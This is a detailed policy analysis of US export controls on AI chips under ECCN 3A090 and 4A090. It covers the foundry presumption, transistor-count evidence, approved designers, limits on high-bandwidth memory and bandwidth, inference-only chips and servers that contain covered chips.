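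By 2025 BIS had concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could reach the 3A090 thresholds. A customer could also order a die just under that count and pay another company to package it into a larger product that the foundry might never see. A contract might bar even a foundry that did its own packaging from studying the customer's design file, and BIS noted that performance is hard to judge from such a file.

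BIS therefore turned to facts that manufacturers can check. A foundry always knows which process it used, and it can estimate how many transistors a product contains, with the packaging company's help if necessary. Neither fact is enough to determine a chip's TPP, so BIS used them to assign the burden of proof.

### How the presumption works

The rule added Note 1 to 3A090.a, and companies had to comply from January 31, 2025. A foundry or an outside packaging and testing company (an OSAT, in the industry's abbreviation) goes through these steps:

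1. **Check the process.** The presumption applies to logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometer node or below, or with non-planar transistors. It does not apply to memory chips.
2. **Presume coverage.** Before exporting such a chip, or moving it within a foreign country, the company must presume that the chip belongs to 3A090.a and that its designer made or marketed it for data centers.
3. **Look for acceptable evidence.** Any one of three kinds overcomes the presumption:
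   - *Designer's figures:* an approved or authorized designer supplies a datasheet or statement of TPP and performance density that puts the chip outside 3A090.a.
   - *Foundry's count:* the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
   - *Packager's count:* an OSAT on a BIS list packages the chip and attests to the same thing.
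4. **Otherwise, treat the chip as 3A090.a.** The company must meet every license requirement for that tier.

The process test in step 1 covers far more than AI accelerators, because phone processors, laptop chips and many car chips are made with the same processes. BIS excluded computers that have their own control entries, so the presumption mostly matters when a foundry ships chips to a designer or a packaging plant.

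When a chip is presumed to be for data centers, the company also cannot use the Note 2 exclusion or ship the chip under license exception NAC or ACA.

Under the rule, foundries may still accept designers' own reports, but from fewer designers. NVIDIA is an approved designer, so its own figures are enough to clear the H20, which is below the thresholds. The figures only have to show that a chip is outside 3A090.a, so they could also clear a 3A090.b chip, which would then face the lower tier's controls. The presumption addresses false figures and has no effect on a vendor that designs a chip to fall just below the thresholds and reports its figures accurately.

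### Estimating the number of transistors

The simplest way to estimate a die's transistor count is to multiply its area by the highest number of transistors that its process can fit into a square millimeter. The company then adds up the counts for all the logic dies in the package made with the advanced processes, so splitting one large die into several does not lower the total.

Huawei's original Ascend 910, introduced in 2019, is a useful test. Its main die measured 456 square millimeters and came from a 7-nanometer process. A separate 168-square-millimeter die for input and output came from a 16-nanometer process. With rough densities of 90 million and 29 million transistors per square millimeter, the calculation is:

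- Main die: 456 × 90 million = 41.0 billion
- Input and output die: 168 × 29 million = 4.9 billion
- Package: about 46 billion

That count is below the 50 billion transistors of the 2023 warning sign and well above the new limit of 30 billion. Huawei rated the chip at 256 teraflops at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 4,096 and a performance density of 6.6 across both dies. Those figures would have put it in 3A090.a, so BIS was right that a chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors could fall under that entry.

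Few designs pack transistors at the maximum density across the whole chip, so this method tends to overestimate the count. In a close case, the company may instead use standard software to count the transistors in the design file.

The limit rises later for packages without high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory on most large AI accelerators. The last column below shows how much 7-nanometer logic would fit under the higher limit at a density of 90 million transistors per square millimeter.

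| Date of shipment | Limit with high-bandwidth memory | Limit without it | Area that fits without it (square millimeters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion | 333 |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion | 389 |
| 2028 | 30 billion | No higher limit stated | 333, read literally |
| 2029 onward | 30 billion | 40 billion | 444 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably meant the 35-billion-transistor limit to last through 2028, but the note specifies only shipments "completed in 2027". Another passage in the note has the test backwards, requiring the presumption for packages *below* 30 billion transistors. BIS's explanation of the rule uses "exceeding", which is the only reading that makes sense. BIS repeated the reversed wording when it reprinted the entry in February 2025.

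Transistor count can overstate or understate a chip's TPP. Apple's M1 Max, a laptop chip from 2021, has 57 billion transistors but a TPP in the hundreds, because most of its transistors do something other than multiply matrices. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832. A chip with the same ratio and 29 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,700, enough to fall under 3A090.a. BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a product below the transistor limit would be an advanced AI chip. That may be true of ordinary products, but a designer who wants to evade the controls could deliberately stay below the limit. When a foundry or packager relies on the transistor count, nobody has to report the TPP.

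### Approved and authorized designers

BIS named 33 approved designers in January 2025. They include chip companies such as NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Broadcom and Qualcomm, and large buyers that design chips for themselves, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla. Boeing, Nokia and Sony are also on the list. Cerebras is one of the few young AI chip companies included. The list omits Achronix, the small FPGA vendor.

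To join, a designer applies to a committee of several government agencies. The committee considers the applicant's compliance record, ownership, relationships with other companies and ability to prevent diversion, and the applicant must agree to on-site inspections by American officials. For the first list, the committee also considered whether a company had a long history of buying advanced chips. A designer with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country cannot apply. A refusal creates no new license requirement.

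Authorized designers get the same benefit without prior vetting. The designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries, mainly American allies and members of export control arrangements. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent can be located in Macau or an embargoed country. The designer must also give the foundry information for quarterly reports to BIS, including the products and quantities it bought.

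The foundry also fills in a questionnaire on each authorized designer. Some questions are meant to detect shell companies: whether the designer lacks a website, has a phone number with another country's code, or is paying more than the market price, and whether the final destination is a freight forwarder. The foundry must investigate any "yes" before it ships.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant this arrangement to be temporary. Under the original rule, only designers that had applied for approval could be authorized after April 13, 2026, and their authorized status would end 180 days after they applied. Six days before that deadline, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to December 31, 2026. BIS said it needed more time to process applications, and it expected the extension to produce 20 more approved designers.

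Companies that apply early could be worse off under this wording. If a designer applied on June 1, 2026, its 180 days would end on November 28, before the new regime starts. If BIS had not decided by January, that designer would apparently lose its status then, while one that applied on December 31 would keep it until late June 2027. In its summary, BIS wrote that applicants may be authorized for 180 days *after* the deadline, which would avoid this result but does not match the text of Note 1.

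Designer status also matters for chips that actually fall under 3A090.a. A license exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing lets companies ship controlled chips to many private firms for development, production or storage. In January 2025, BIS limited its use for 3A090.a chips to those from approved or authorized designers. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule left the exception in place.

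### The November 2026 change

On November 19, 2026, as part of its rule on remote access, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the presumption harder for some designers to overcome. The change applies to designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where they are located or where their ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS said it wanted oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced chip factories elsewhere.

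The most detailed account is 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in the Korean trade newspaper ETNews. A foundry or packager can no longer rely on a transistor count if the designer is in, or has an ultimate parent in, one of the country groups that already faced license requirements, which include China and Russia. The same applies to the five countries, including Singapore, that BIS added to the license requirement in November. The foundry or packager can rely only on figures from an approved or authorized designer. According to 이, the change targets Chinese-funded companies in Southeast Asia that split a design to stay under the transistor limit and have Korean or Taiwanese foundries make it.

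| Designer | Evidence the foundry could use before November 19, 2026 | Evidence it can use now |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, such as NVIDIA or Cerebras | Designer's figures or a transistor count | No change |
| Not approved, based in Taiwan or an eligible allied country | Designer's figures, if authorized, or a transistor count | No change yet; must apply for approval to stay authorized after December 31 |
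| Not approved, based in one of the five added countries | Transistor count | None until BIS approves the designer |
| Based in China or owned by a Chinese parent | Transistor count | None |

None of the five added countries belongs to the groups whose designers can be authorized, so a Singaporean startup has to get full approval. A Chinese designer cannot get full approval. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a 2025 phone processor, has 19 billion transistors, far below the transistor limit. Before the change, that count alone could have cleared such a chip for shipment to China, but now the foundry would have to treat it as a data center accelerator.

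The same rule withdrew the worldwide license requirement, which had made a presumed chip difficult to ship almost anywhere. A foundry sending a presumed chip to a German designer in Germany now appears to need no license. The presumption still matters if the foundry sends the chip to Malaysia for packaging, because Malaysia is one of the five added countries. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

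### Which vendors the presumption burdens

The presumption places little burden on a large, established vendor. NVIDIA sends its foundry a datasheet, which it has to write for its customers anyway. The burden is heaviest on designers that are small, new or missing from the list. Small and medium-sized companies without approved status were reportedly the main users of the transistor counts.

These companies are also the least able to prove themselves, because a startup with its first chip has no history of buying advanced chips and no export record for the committee to examine. If the founders set up in Singapore, the foundry cannot clear their chip even if it has only 5 billion transistors and runs a security camera. BIS expected the January 2025 rule to add about 375 license applications a year, a small number for the whole industry. But waiting for one delayed license could use up much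 of a startup's remaining money.

There is a reasonable security case for putting the burden there. A shell company looks much like a startup because both are new, little known and without a record. A foundry that waited for proof of deception would often find out only after someone had taken the product apart, as TSMC did. Still, the rule sorts designers largely by reputation and nationality, which are poor indicators of how fast their chips are.

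### Why a presumed chip is not automatically a 3A090 chip

Under Note 1, the presumption "does not apply to any entity other than" the foundry or packaging company. Suppose a Singaporean designer orders a chip with a true TPP of 900. The foundry has no acceptable evidence to rebut the presumption, so it obtains a license and ships the chip as if it were in 3A090.a. After receiving the chip, the designer classifies it by its actual performance, and a TPP of 900 is outside 3A090.

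A bill that requires location verification on chips "classified under 3A090" would therefore not cover this chip merely because the foundry had to presume that 3A090 covered it. BIS's own rules distinguish a presumed classification from an actual one. Foundries must report chips "specified under ECCN 3A090.a *or presumed to be* specified" there (emphasis added), and the second phrase would be unnecessary if the two were the same.

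Congress could still include the Singaporean chip by accident if a bill covered every chip exported under a 3A090.a license, because the foundry's license application would use that classification. The designer would then have to add a location feature to a product with less than 6 percent of the H100's TPP. To avoid this, the bill could refer to the performance thresholds themselves.

The line is also less clear when one company is both vendor and manufacturer. Samsung designs phone processors and runs a foundry. It was on the January 2025 list of packaging companies, but not on the list of approved designers. When Samsung exports its own advanced chip, the presumption seems to apply to it as the foundry, even though it is also the vendor and knows the chip's true TPP. Even then, the presumption governs Samsung's export and does not change the chip's actual specifications.

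The opposite error is more serious for security. If a designer falsely reports a TPP of 1,500 for a chip that reaches 6,000, the chip is still legally in 3A090.a, and a mandate based on that entry would cover it. But if the vendor uses its own false figure to decide whether to comply, the law has no practical effect until someone else measures the chip.

### Reversing the burden of proof in a mandate

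Congress could deal with false figures by borrowing BIS's method. A mandate might cover any data center chip that has at least 30 billion transistors and is made with an advanced process, unless the vendor proves that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the thresholds. The government would then not have to discover that a vendor's figures were false for the mandate to apply.

The presumption would be much harsher under a governance mandate than under export controls. A foundry that cannot overcome it can apply for a license and ship the same chip later. A vendor that cannot overcome it under a mandate would have to change the hardware, which can take another year of design and manufacturing if the chip is already finished. Vendors would therefore need a binding answer while they could still alter the design. BIS already issues official classifications on request, and Congress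 could build on that process by adding a deadline for decisions and protection for vendors that disclose their designs truthfully.

The evidence should also be about the chip rather than the vendor. Approved status helps a foundry decide whom to believe, but in a hardware mandate it would let NVIDIA rebut the presumption with a datasheet while an unknown competitor faced an investigation. A laboratory test would apply equally to both, but it can only prove that a chip reaches a threshold. Software might hold the chip below its peak during the test, and the owner could remove the limit afterward. To show that a chip cannot go faster, the vendor would probably have to let BIS or an independent laboratory examine the design file. Many vendors would resist that, and the examiners would face the difficulty that BIS described when it gave up on having foundries do the same work.

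Reversing the burden of proof would help most against designers who intend to deceive, but they are also the least likely to build in a working location feature. Honest vendors would mostly be proving what they already report. It makes more sense to keep defining covered chips by the ordinary thresholds and demand proof only when there is a specific reason to doubt a vendor's figures, such as a transistor count or die area that does not fit the claimed TPP.

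## Inference chips and the addition of memory bandwidth

Even an accurate TPP figure doesn't account for memory bandwidth, which often matters more than arithmetic speed when a chip runs a trained language model. Between December 2024 and January 2026, BIS responded by adding memory chips to 3A090, restricting NVIDIA's H20 and similar processors because of their bandwidth, and setting a bandwidth ceiling for exports it might approve. It did not change how 3A090.a and 3A090.b classify a processor.

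### Why memory speed limits text generation

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, a chip typically has to use all of the model's parameters, the numbers that the developer set during training. (Some models use only part of theirs for each token.) The parameters of a large model don't fit inside a GPU's processor, so the chip reads them from memory again for every token. For a single user, this sets an upper limit:

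**Tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model in memory**

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The main version of the H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most 48 tokens per second. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most 57.

Both chips could generate far more tokens per second if arithmetic were the only limit. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 140 billion operations. At their peak 8-bit rates, the H100 could do the arithmetic for about 14,100 tokens per second and the H20 for about 2,100. With a single user, both chips spend nearly all their time waiting for memory, so the H20's slower arithmetic does not slow its output.

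Operators reduce the waiting by serving many users at once. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to every user's next token, so total output grows with the number of users until arithmetic speed becomes the limit.

| Users served at once | H100, total tokens per second | H20, total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 57 |
| 16 | 766 | 914 |
| 44 | 2,106 | 2,114 |
| 200 | 9,571 | 2,114 |

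By this estimate, the H20 is ahead up to about 44 users, and the H100 is far ahead after that. But each conversation also needs its own memory, because the chip stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and rereads them for each new one. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, a 4,000-token conversation takes about 0.66 gigabytes at 8 bits. Once the model is loaded, an H100 with 80 gigabytes has room for about 15 such conversations, and an H20 with 96 gigabytes has room for about 39. A single H100 therefore runs out of memory before its faster arithmetic helps. An operator who spreads the model over eight H100s has room for hundreds of conversations, enough for the faster arithmetic to help.

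The H20 is also slow at prefill, the arithmetic-heavy stage in which the model processes the prompt. At peak rates, the arithmetic for a 10,000-token prompt takes about 0.7 seconds on an H100 and 4.7 seconds on an H20. The H20's strength at inference is mainly that it generates text quickly.

### The control on high-bandwidth memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted the memory itself. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) chips that sits next to the processor in the same package. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024) added paragraph 3A090.c, which companies had to comply with from December 31, 2024. It covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December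 5, 2024, Chip Controls*.

An exporter calculates memory bandwidth density by dividing a memory stack's bandwidth by the area it occupies. The main version of the H100 has five active stacks, each of which supplies 670 gigabytes per second from about 120 square millimeters. Their density is about 5.6 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, well above the limit in 3A090.c. A stack of HBM2, a generation from 2016, delivers 256 gigabytes per second from about 92 square millimeters. Its density is 2.8, so 3A090.c covers this older memory too.

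The Bureau of Industry and Security still allows some older memory to ship under a license exception. The stack's density must be below 3.3, and the seller must have its headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries and no ultimate parent in an embargoed country. For deliveries to China, the company that designed the finished package must buy the memory directly. An HBM2 stack could qualify, but the H100's memory stacks could not.

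The control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) targeted China's own chip industry. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* explains that HBM can be controlled separately because manufacturers make it apart from the processor and join the two during packaging. It also found that the control was having an effect, but that Chinese companies were still obtaining HBM through loopholes and were buying equipment to make their own.

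Paragraph 3A090.c doesn't apply to a finished accelerator whose main function is processing, and the accelerator's memory doesn't count toward its classification under the other two paragraphs. As a result, in early 2025 a Chinese company could buy an H20 with its memory stacks attached but could not buy the same stacks separately without a license.

A governance mandate should exclude 3A090.c, the entry for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A bill covering "any item classified under 3A090" would require location verification from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the main makers of HBM, even though a memory stack has no network connection and cannot answer a timed message by itself. BIS has already written this exclusion into its November 2026 control on remote access, according to Morrison Foerster.

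### The April 2025 license requirement

On April 9, 2025, the U.S. government told NVIDIA that it needed a license to send the H20 to China and other embargoed destinations, or to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there. NVIDIA told investors that the requirement also covered any other circuit "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government said it was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one.

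AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, disclosed a new license requirement with the same destinations for the MI308 and warned of charges of up to about $800 million. Neither company gave a bandwidth figure. The numbers became public through Intel, which had written to its Chinese customers. investingLive, relaying a *Financial Times* report, listed them. A chip needed a license if it reached any one of these:

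- total DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second
- input and output bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes per second
- a combined 1,700 gigabytes per second

These limits are much stricter than NVIDIA's wording suggests. The phrase "the H20's memory bandwidth" would literally mean 4,000 gigabytes per second, almost three times Intel's figure. The companies may have received different letters, or NVIDIA may have summarized its letter loosely.

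NVIDIA (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the license requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments. From August 2025 the US government granted licenses for some H20 sales, and officials said they expected the government to receive 15 percent or more of the revenue.

Vendors soon designed products around the new limits too. NVIDIA's RTX 5090D, the Chinese version of its best gaming card, has a memory bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second. The RTX 5090D V2, which followed in August 2025, has 1,344, which is 4 percent below the limit. Its expansion slot adds about 128, bringing the total to about 1,472, which is still below the combined limit. Reuters reported the same month that the RTX6000D, another NVIDIA product for China, had a memory bandwidth of 1,398.

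BIS imposed the requirement through letters to individual companies instead of adding the bandwidth limits to 3A090. This let it act within days, but a company that got no letter might not know the limits existed. The H20 also stayed outside 3A090, so for a governance mandate to reach chips like it, Congress would have to write its own bandwidth test, as the sponsors of some bills have done.

### The January 2026 ceilings

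BIS put memory bandwidth into a published rule on AI processors in January 2026, this time to allow sales. Before then, it normally presumed that it would deny a license to send a 3A090.a chip to China. Its rule in the Federal Register (2026) promises case-by-case review for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau if a chip has both:

- a TPP below 21,000
- a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second

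BIS named NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

| Chip | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Below both ceilings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B300 | about 56,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X's TPP is less than half a percent below the ceiling of 21,000, so BIS probably chose that number to include the chip. The ceilings do not change any chip's classification.

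A product that meets the ceilings must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders. Total exports of the product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what American customers have received, measured in TPP. The Chinese buyer must screen its cloud customers, and the application must describe the physical security of the site.

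An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the exporter stated. Software could still limit a chip's performance during the test. The rule partly addresses this by requiring the exporter to explain any change to the product's specifications since launch.

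These conditions favor a vendor with large American sales. A Korean startup that has sold 1,000 accelerators in the United States could send at most 500 to China, and only from American territory. If it shipped the same chips directly from Korea and they were subject to the EAR, BIS would review the license application under a presumption of denial.

The rule does not require location verification. BIS relies on documents and inspections, which cannot easily show whether a chip is still at the approved site a year later. A location feature could help, but it works only when the chip is switched on, so it could not check chips in storage. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were being stored in Hong Kong until Beijing allowed large-scale imports.

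NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive gave no reason for stopping.

### Inference-only processors under 3A090

Entry 3A090 has no exemption for chips that only run trained models. It counts multiply-accumulate operations, which chips perform in both training and inference. The table applies the 2023 thresholds to four accelerators designed for inference, using their vendors' published 8-bit rates.

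| Chip | Market | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Die area (square millimeters) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq LPU, first generation | Data centers | 750 | 6,000 | 725 | 8.3 | 3A090.a |
| FuriosaAI RNGD | Data centers | 512 | 4,096 | 653 | 6.3 | 3A090.a |
| Axelera Metis | Cameras, robots, industrial computers | 210 | about 1,680 | 144 | 11.6 | Outside, by Note 2 |
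| Axelera Europa | Mostly the same | 629 | 5,032 | Not needed | Not needed | 3A090.a, may use NAC or ACA |

Groq's LPU reaches the higher tier on TPP alone, but only because of its 8-bit mode. At 16 bits the chip performs 188 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 3,008 and a density of 4.1, which would make it a 3A090.b chip. The LPU is made on a 14-nanometer process that was already old when the chip appeared, so 3A090 covers older silicon as well as the newest.

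The classification of the RNGD, a chip from the Korean startup FuriosaAI, depends on its performance density. With the same performance on a die 6 percent larger, it would fall in 3A090.b. To fall outside 3A090, it would need more than 2,560 square millimeters of logic, about four times what it has. FuriosaAI sells the RNGD partly on its low power use, so spreading the circuits over a much larger area would make little sense.

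The Metis, from the Dutch company Axelera, is the most surprising case. It is commonly used to recognize objects in video and typically uses less than 10 watts, compared with up to 700 for an H100. Its total processing performance is still just above the floor of 1,600, and its performance density is higher than Groq's. Only Note 2 keeps it out of 3A090.a, the H100's tier.

Axelera's next chip, the Europa, has a total processing performance above 4,800, so Note 2 cannot exclude it. Its memory supplies only about 200 gigabytes per second. Running a language model that takes up 8 gigabytes, it could produce about 25 tokens per second for one user. The H20, which 3A090 doesn't cover, could produce 500.

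Most low-power chips are far below the thresholds. The Hailo-8, a popular accelerator for cameras, performs 26 trillion 8-bit operations per second and has a TPP of 208.

### Chips that keep the model in on-chip memory

Groq's chip, the LPU, has no DRAM attached. It stores parameters in static random-access memory (SRAM) on the processor die. SRAM is much faster than DRAM but takes up far more silicon per bit. The first-generation LPU has only 230 megabytes of SRAM, which it can read at about 80,000 gigabytes per second, or 24 times the H100's memory bandwidth.

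A 70-gigabyte model needs at least 305 of Groq's chips just to hold its parameters. Each chip stores a small part of the model and passes its results to the next. Such a system is large and expensive, but it can generate text very quickly for each user. In December 2025 NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology, so the largest vendor now also has an interest in the design.

The January 2026 rule defines total DRAM bandwidth as the rate between the processor and its DRAM chips, whether these are in the same package or elsewhere on the board. The definition does not count SRAM, so Groq's chip has a total DRAM bandwidth of zero. Its TPP of 6,000 is also below the ceiling of 21,000. The chip would therefore meet both technical criteria for case-by-case review, although its on-chip SRAM bandwidth is 12 times the DRAM limit. The DRAM limit in Intel's letter does not cover SRAM either.

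The gap does little harm in Groq's case, because the TPP threshold covers the chip anyway. But a slower data center chip with the same SRAM and a TPP of 1,500 would fall outside 3A090 at any performance density, and outside any test based on DRAM. A buyer could connect several hundred of these chips to serve a large model, if the links between them stayed below the input and output limits.

Adding SRAM to the bandwidth formula would catch many chips with no special value for AI. Ordinary processors use SRAM as a cache, a small store for data they will need again soon, and many of these caches are fast enough to exceed a limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second. A limit on SRAM capacity alone would have a similar problem, because AMD's EPYC 9684X, a general-purpose server processor, has more than 1,100 megabytes of cache, about five times as much SRAM as the LPU. BIS could instead combine a capacity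 limit with a lower TPP floor for data center chips. A floor of 1,000, for example, would cover the imaginary chip but not the server processor, whose TPP is in the hundreds.

### Chips with the model wired into them

Taalas, a Canadian startup, went further in 2026 with its HC1 chip. Taalas built the parameters of one model, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, into the silicon, so the chip does not have to fetch them from separate memory. The company reports about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. Customers can make small adjustments to the model, but to run a different one they need Taalas to manufacture a new version of the chip.

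TPP depends on the number of multiply-accumulate operations, which BIS defines with the formula D = A × B + C. Most chips must handle any values of A and B, but in a hard-wired chip A is a parameter that never changes, so the designer can simplify the multiplication circuit. Multiplying a binary number by 4 shifts its digits two places to the left, which takes only wires. Multiplying by 5 takes the same shift and one addition. If the parameter is zero, the designer can leave the circuit out.

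The better reading of the technical notes is that each multiplication by a constant counts as an operation. Taalas could argue that a circuit without a general multiplier performs no multiply-accumulate operations, and the notes do not address constants. But the argument is weak, because the formula describes a calculation rather than a circuit and does not require A to be variable. If BIS accepted the argument, a vendor could avoid 3A090 at any speed by fixing the parameters. Whether parameters equal to zero count is an open question. BIS ignores the extra speed that other chips get by skipping zeros, which suggests counting only the operations the circuit actually performs.

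Even if constants count, the result is uncertain. At 17,000 tokens per second and 8 billion parameters, the HC1 performs about 136 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second. Taalas stores the parameters in 3 and 6 bits, but the longer input sets the bit length, and the longer input may be the data passing through the model.

| Length of the longer input | TPP | Density on the 815-square-millimeter die | Result for a data center chip |
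|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | about 1,630 | 2.0 | Outside |
| 8 bits | about 2,180 | 2.7 | Outside |
| 16 bits | about 4,350 | 5.3 | 3A090.b |

These figures are minimums because they are based on the speed for one user, while BIS uses the theoretical peak. Each token passes through the model's 32 layers one after another. If the chip can work on a different user's token in each layer at once, its peak could be up to 32 times higher, which would put it in 3A090.a at any of these bit lengths. Taalas knows whether the design allows this, but an outsider can't tell from the single-user figure.

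Covering the HC1 seems to add little security, because the chip cannot train a model and anyone can download the model it runs. Covering a version with a secret frontier model would add more, since a smuggled chip would give the buyer permanent use of that model. The model's developer would also have its own reason to want location verification.

### Whether a mandate should cover inference chips

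Controls that ignored inference would leave out much of what makes AI chips valuable. A developer trains a model once but may run it for millions of users, or as software agents that work for hours. BIS already treats inference as a concern. The January rule requires a Chinese site to limit which cloud customers can use the chips for training and inference.

Developers also use inference to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to favor the better ones. Suppose writing the attempts, which is inference, takes 70 percent of the time in each round. A chip that generates text twice as fast would then shorten the round by 35 percent, even if it could not do the adjustment step.

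An exemption for "inference chips" would be hard to enforce. Verdict (2025), citing Bloomberg, described the H20 as suitable for inference. But Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story, reported that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in April 2025 that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model. Vendors would also have a strong reason to label their products "inference chips" if the label determined which chips were exempt.

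Some chips are unsuitable for training large models. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. That fits on 14 H100s but would take almost 4,900 of Groq's chips. Requiring location verification on such a chip protects only against its use for inference. The cost of the requirement would often fall on startups with only one or two products.

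Vendors may also lose customers who distrust the mandated feature. In 2025, after members of Congress had proposed mandatory features for AI chips, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether NVIDIA's H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. NVIDIA replied that the chip had none, but the accusation discouraged buyers. A small vendor would find it harder to survive a similar dispute.

On balance, a mandate should cover data center inference chips that meet the ordinary thresholds, because buyers can use them for much of the work the controls are meant to restrict. It should also have a bandwidth test to reach chips like the H20. That test needs a TPP floor because bandwidth alone would cover some processors for scientific computing, and the input and output limit could cover network switches, which move large amounts of data but do almost no AI arithmetic. With a floor of 1,600 and Intel's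 DRAM limit, the test would add the H20 and leave out the L20, whose memory delivers 864 gigabytes per second.

A bandwidth limit should also become outdated more slowly than a TPP threshold. At the growth rates Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's data center GPUs rises about 11-fold in five years, while their memory bandwidth rises slightly less than threefold.

Congress could also exempt chips with low memory bandwidth. This would spare Axelera the cost of adding a feature to its Europa chip that would protect little. But if Congress counted only DRAM bandwidth, the exemption would also cover Groq's chip, whose DRAM bandwidth is zero. Limiting the exemption to products neither designed nor marketed for data centers would exclude Groq's chip and still cover Europa, though it would again depend partly on how the vendor markets the chip.

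## Servers and data centers that contain covered chips

Most customers for AI chips buy servers that contain them or rent computing time from a company that owns such servers. If BIS controlled only chips, an exporter could avoid the controls on an H100 by installing it in a computer. BIS prevents this with entry 4A090, which covers computers containing 3A090 chips, and with .z paragraphs in nine other entries. As a result, the chip definition also reaches companies that have never designed an accelerator.

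### How coverage passes from a chip to a product

BIS created 4A090 together with 3A090 in October 2022. ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's table of the new controls, describes 4A090 as covering "computers, electronic assemblies, and components" containing chips that 3A090 controls. A circuit board with an accelerator on it is an electronic assembly, so 4A090 can cover the board before anyone builds it into a computer. 4A090 now has two tiers, which match 3A090.a and 3A090.b.

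A product falls under 4A090 if it contains at least one chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds, regardless of its chips' combined performance. A server with eight H20s has a combined TPP of 18,944, more than a single H100's, but it stays outside 4A090 because none of its chips meets those thresholds.

Some products were already on the control list for other reasons, such as encryption. The 2022 rule also covered any other item on the list that met the 3A090 or 4A090 performance levels, but left companies to work out which entries that included. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced this wording with .z paragraphs in nine named entries, four of which matter most for AI hardware.

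| Paragraph | What the entry covers | Example of a .z product |
|---|---|---|
| 3A001.z | Chips and other electronics with older controls | An FPGA with fast data links and a TPP above the 3A090 thresholds |
| 4A003.z | Computers and boards with high 64-bit performance | A server for both scientific computing and AI |
| 5A002.z | Products with controlled encryption | A server that encrypts stored data |
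| 5A992.z | Encryption products that qualify as mass-market goods | A standard server sold through ordinary retail channels |

The other five paragraphs cover certain specialized computers, equipment for breaking encryption or intruding into other systems, and encryption software.

A server's classification number can therefore depend on features that have little to do with AI. Entry 4A003 still uses Adjusted Peak Performance, the older 64-bit measure, with a limit of 70 weighted teraflops. Eight H100s score at least 161. With the B300, NVIDIA gave up most of the 64-bit performance in favor of arithmetic on shorter numbers. It lists eight B300s at about 10 teraflops of 64-bit arithmetic in total, which gives a score of 3 to 9. Only the H100 server exceeds the 4A003 limit, even though the B300 server is much faster for AI. Both servers are still covered by 4A090 or a .z paragraph because they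 contain 3A090.a chips.

As with FPGAs, a bill that left out the .z paragraphs could miss some of these products, such as a server its maker had classified under 5A992.z.

### How a buyer learns that a product is covered

An integrator cannot comply with a mandate if it does not know that a part is covered. BIS faced a similar problem in 2023 and changed the export paperwork.

US export filings normally record only the five-character ECCN, so a server in 5A002.z would look the same as any other encryption product in 5A002, and officials might stop a harmless shipment to check its classification. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore required exporters to put the .z classification at the start of the product description. The commercial invoice must also identify products in 3A090, 4A090 and the seven .z paragraphs for physical goods, and specify whether a chip is in 3A090.a or 3A090.b.

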